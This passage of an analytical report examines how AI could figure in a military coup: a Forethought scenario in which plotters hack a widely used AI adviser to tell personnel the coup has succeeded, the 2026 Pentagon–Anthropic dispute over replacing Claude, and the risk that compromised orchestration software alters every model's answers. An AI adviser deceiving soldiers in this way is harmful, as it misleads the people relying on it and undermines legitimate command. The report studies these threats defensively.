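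A usurper might do better to lie about who is winning. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most military personnel use and have it tell them that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is the method Singh describes, with an AI adviser in place of the radio station, and it doesn't depend on which weapons the audience has. Several companies supply AI advisers in the scenario, but most people use the best one. Maven is not yet an adviser of this kind, and officers who doubted what an adviser told them could telephone one another.

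### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon found out how hard it was to remove one company's AI. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

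Few alternatives to Claude were ready. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* describes it as one of the few advanced language models available for classified work. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). In March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). Staff had to remove Claude from each system, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews.

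But Maven didn't depend on Claude. The Marine Corps decided in March to use the system without it, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. By 11 October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact, although Palantir had good reason to play down any difficulties. The change had taken at most seven and a half months. Meanwhile, in the legal dispute, a judge blocked the government's blacklist in August, but an appeals court upheld a separate supply-chain-risk designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

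One AI supplier was therefore a chokepoint, but only for some months. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for substitutes. It would not have had that time if a supplier had switched off its model without warning, and during a coup even a few days without a substitute could be too long.

Wei and Shu describe how a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority, for example by changing a model in an update, restricting what it will do or threatening to withdraw it. They propose that the state own the software that sends tasks to the models, checks their answers and keeps records, so that it can replace any model without losing control. The proposal is conceptual and untested. It deals well with an uncooperative supplier, but it makes that software more important, because anyone who compromised it could alter the answers of every model behind it, however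 many companies supplied them. Palantir supplies this software for Maven.

### How slowly the US military adopts AI

The coup by hacking that Forethought describes would need large numbers of autonomous weapons, which are still a long way off. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, expects them to become a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to The Record. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is more doubtful, and lists eight kinds of barrier, including technical problems, military culture, testing and the need for human approval. The Army can be slow to change, and took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline.

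Even in Ukraine, where the need is greatest, every unmanned system still requires at least one human pilot, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Steckler thinks the American military may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones. In that case, a plotter who captured all the autonomous drones would still face a force made up mostly of people.

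Software is easier to build and spread than robots, which helps explain why Maven has reached entire military services while autonomous drones have not. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead or slow many commanders well before anyone could take control of an army of robots.

Slow adoption is not a reliable defence. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers to adoption, although some technical and industrial problems would remain. Forethought fears rushed deployment in such a crisis. The Pentagon already weakened one safeguard in May 2025, when it ordered a cut of nearly 74% to its testing office's staff.

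Some of the delay comes from people who don't trust the new software. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Delaying updates this way can also keep out a malicious one, at least for a while, even if the captain doesn't know it is malicious.
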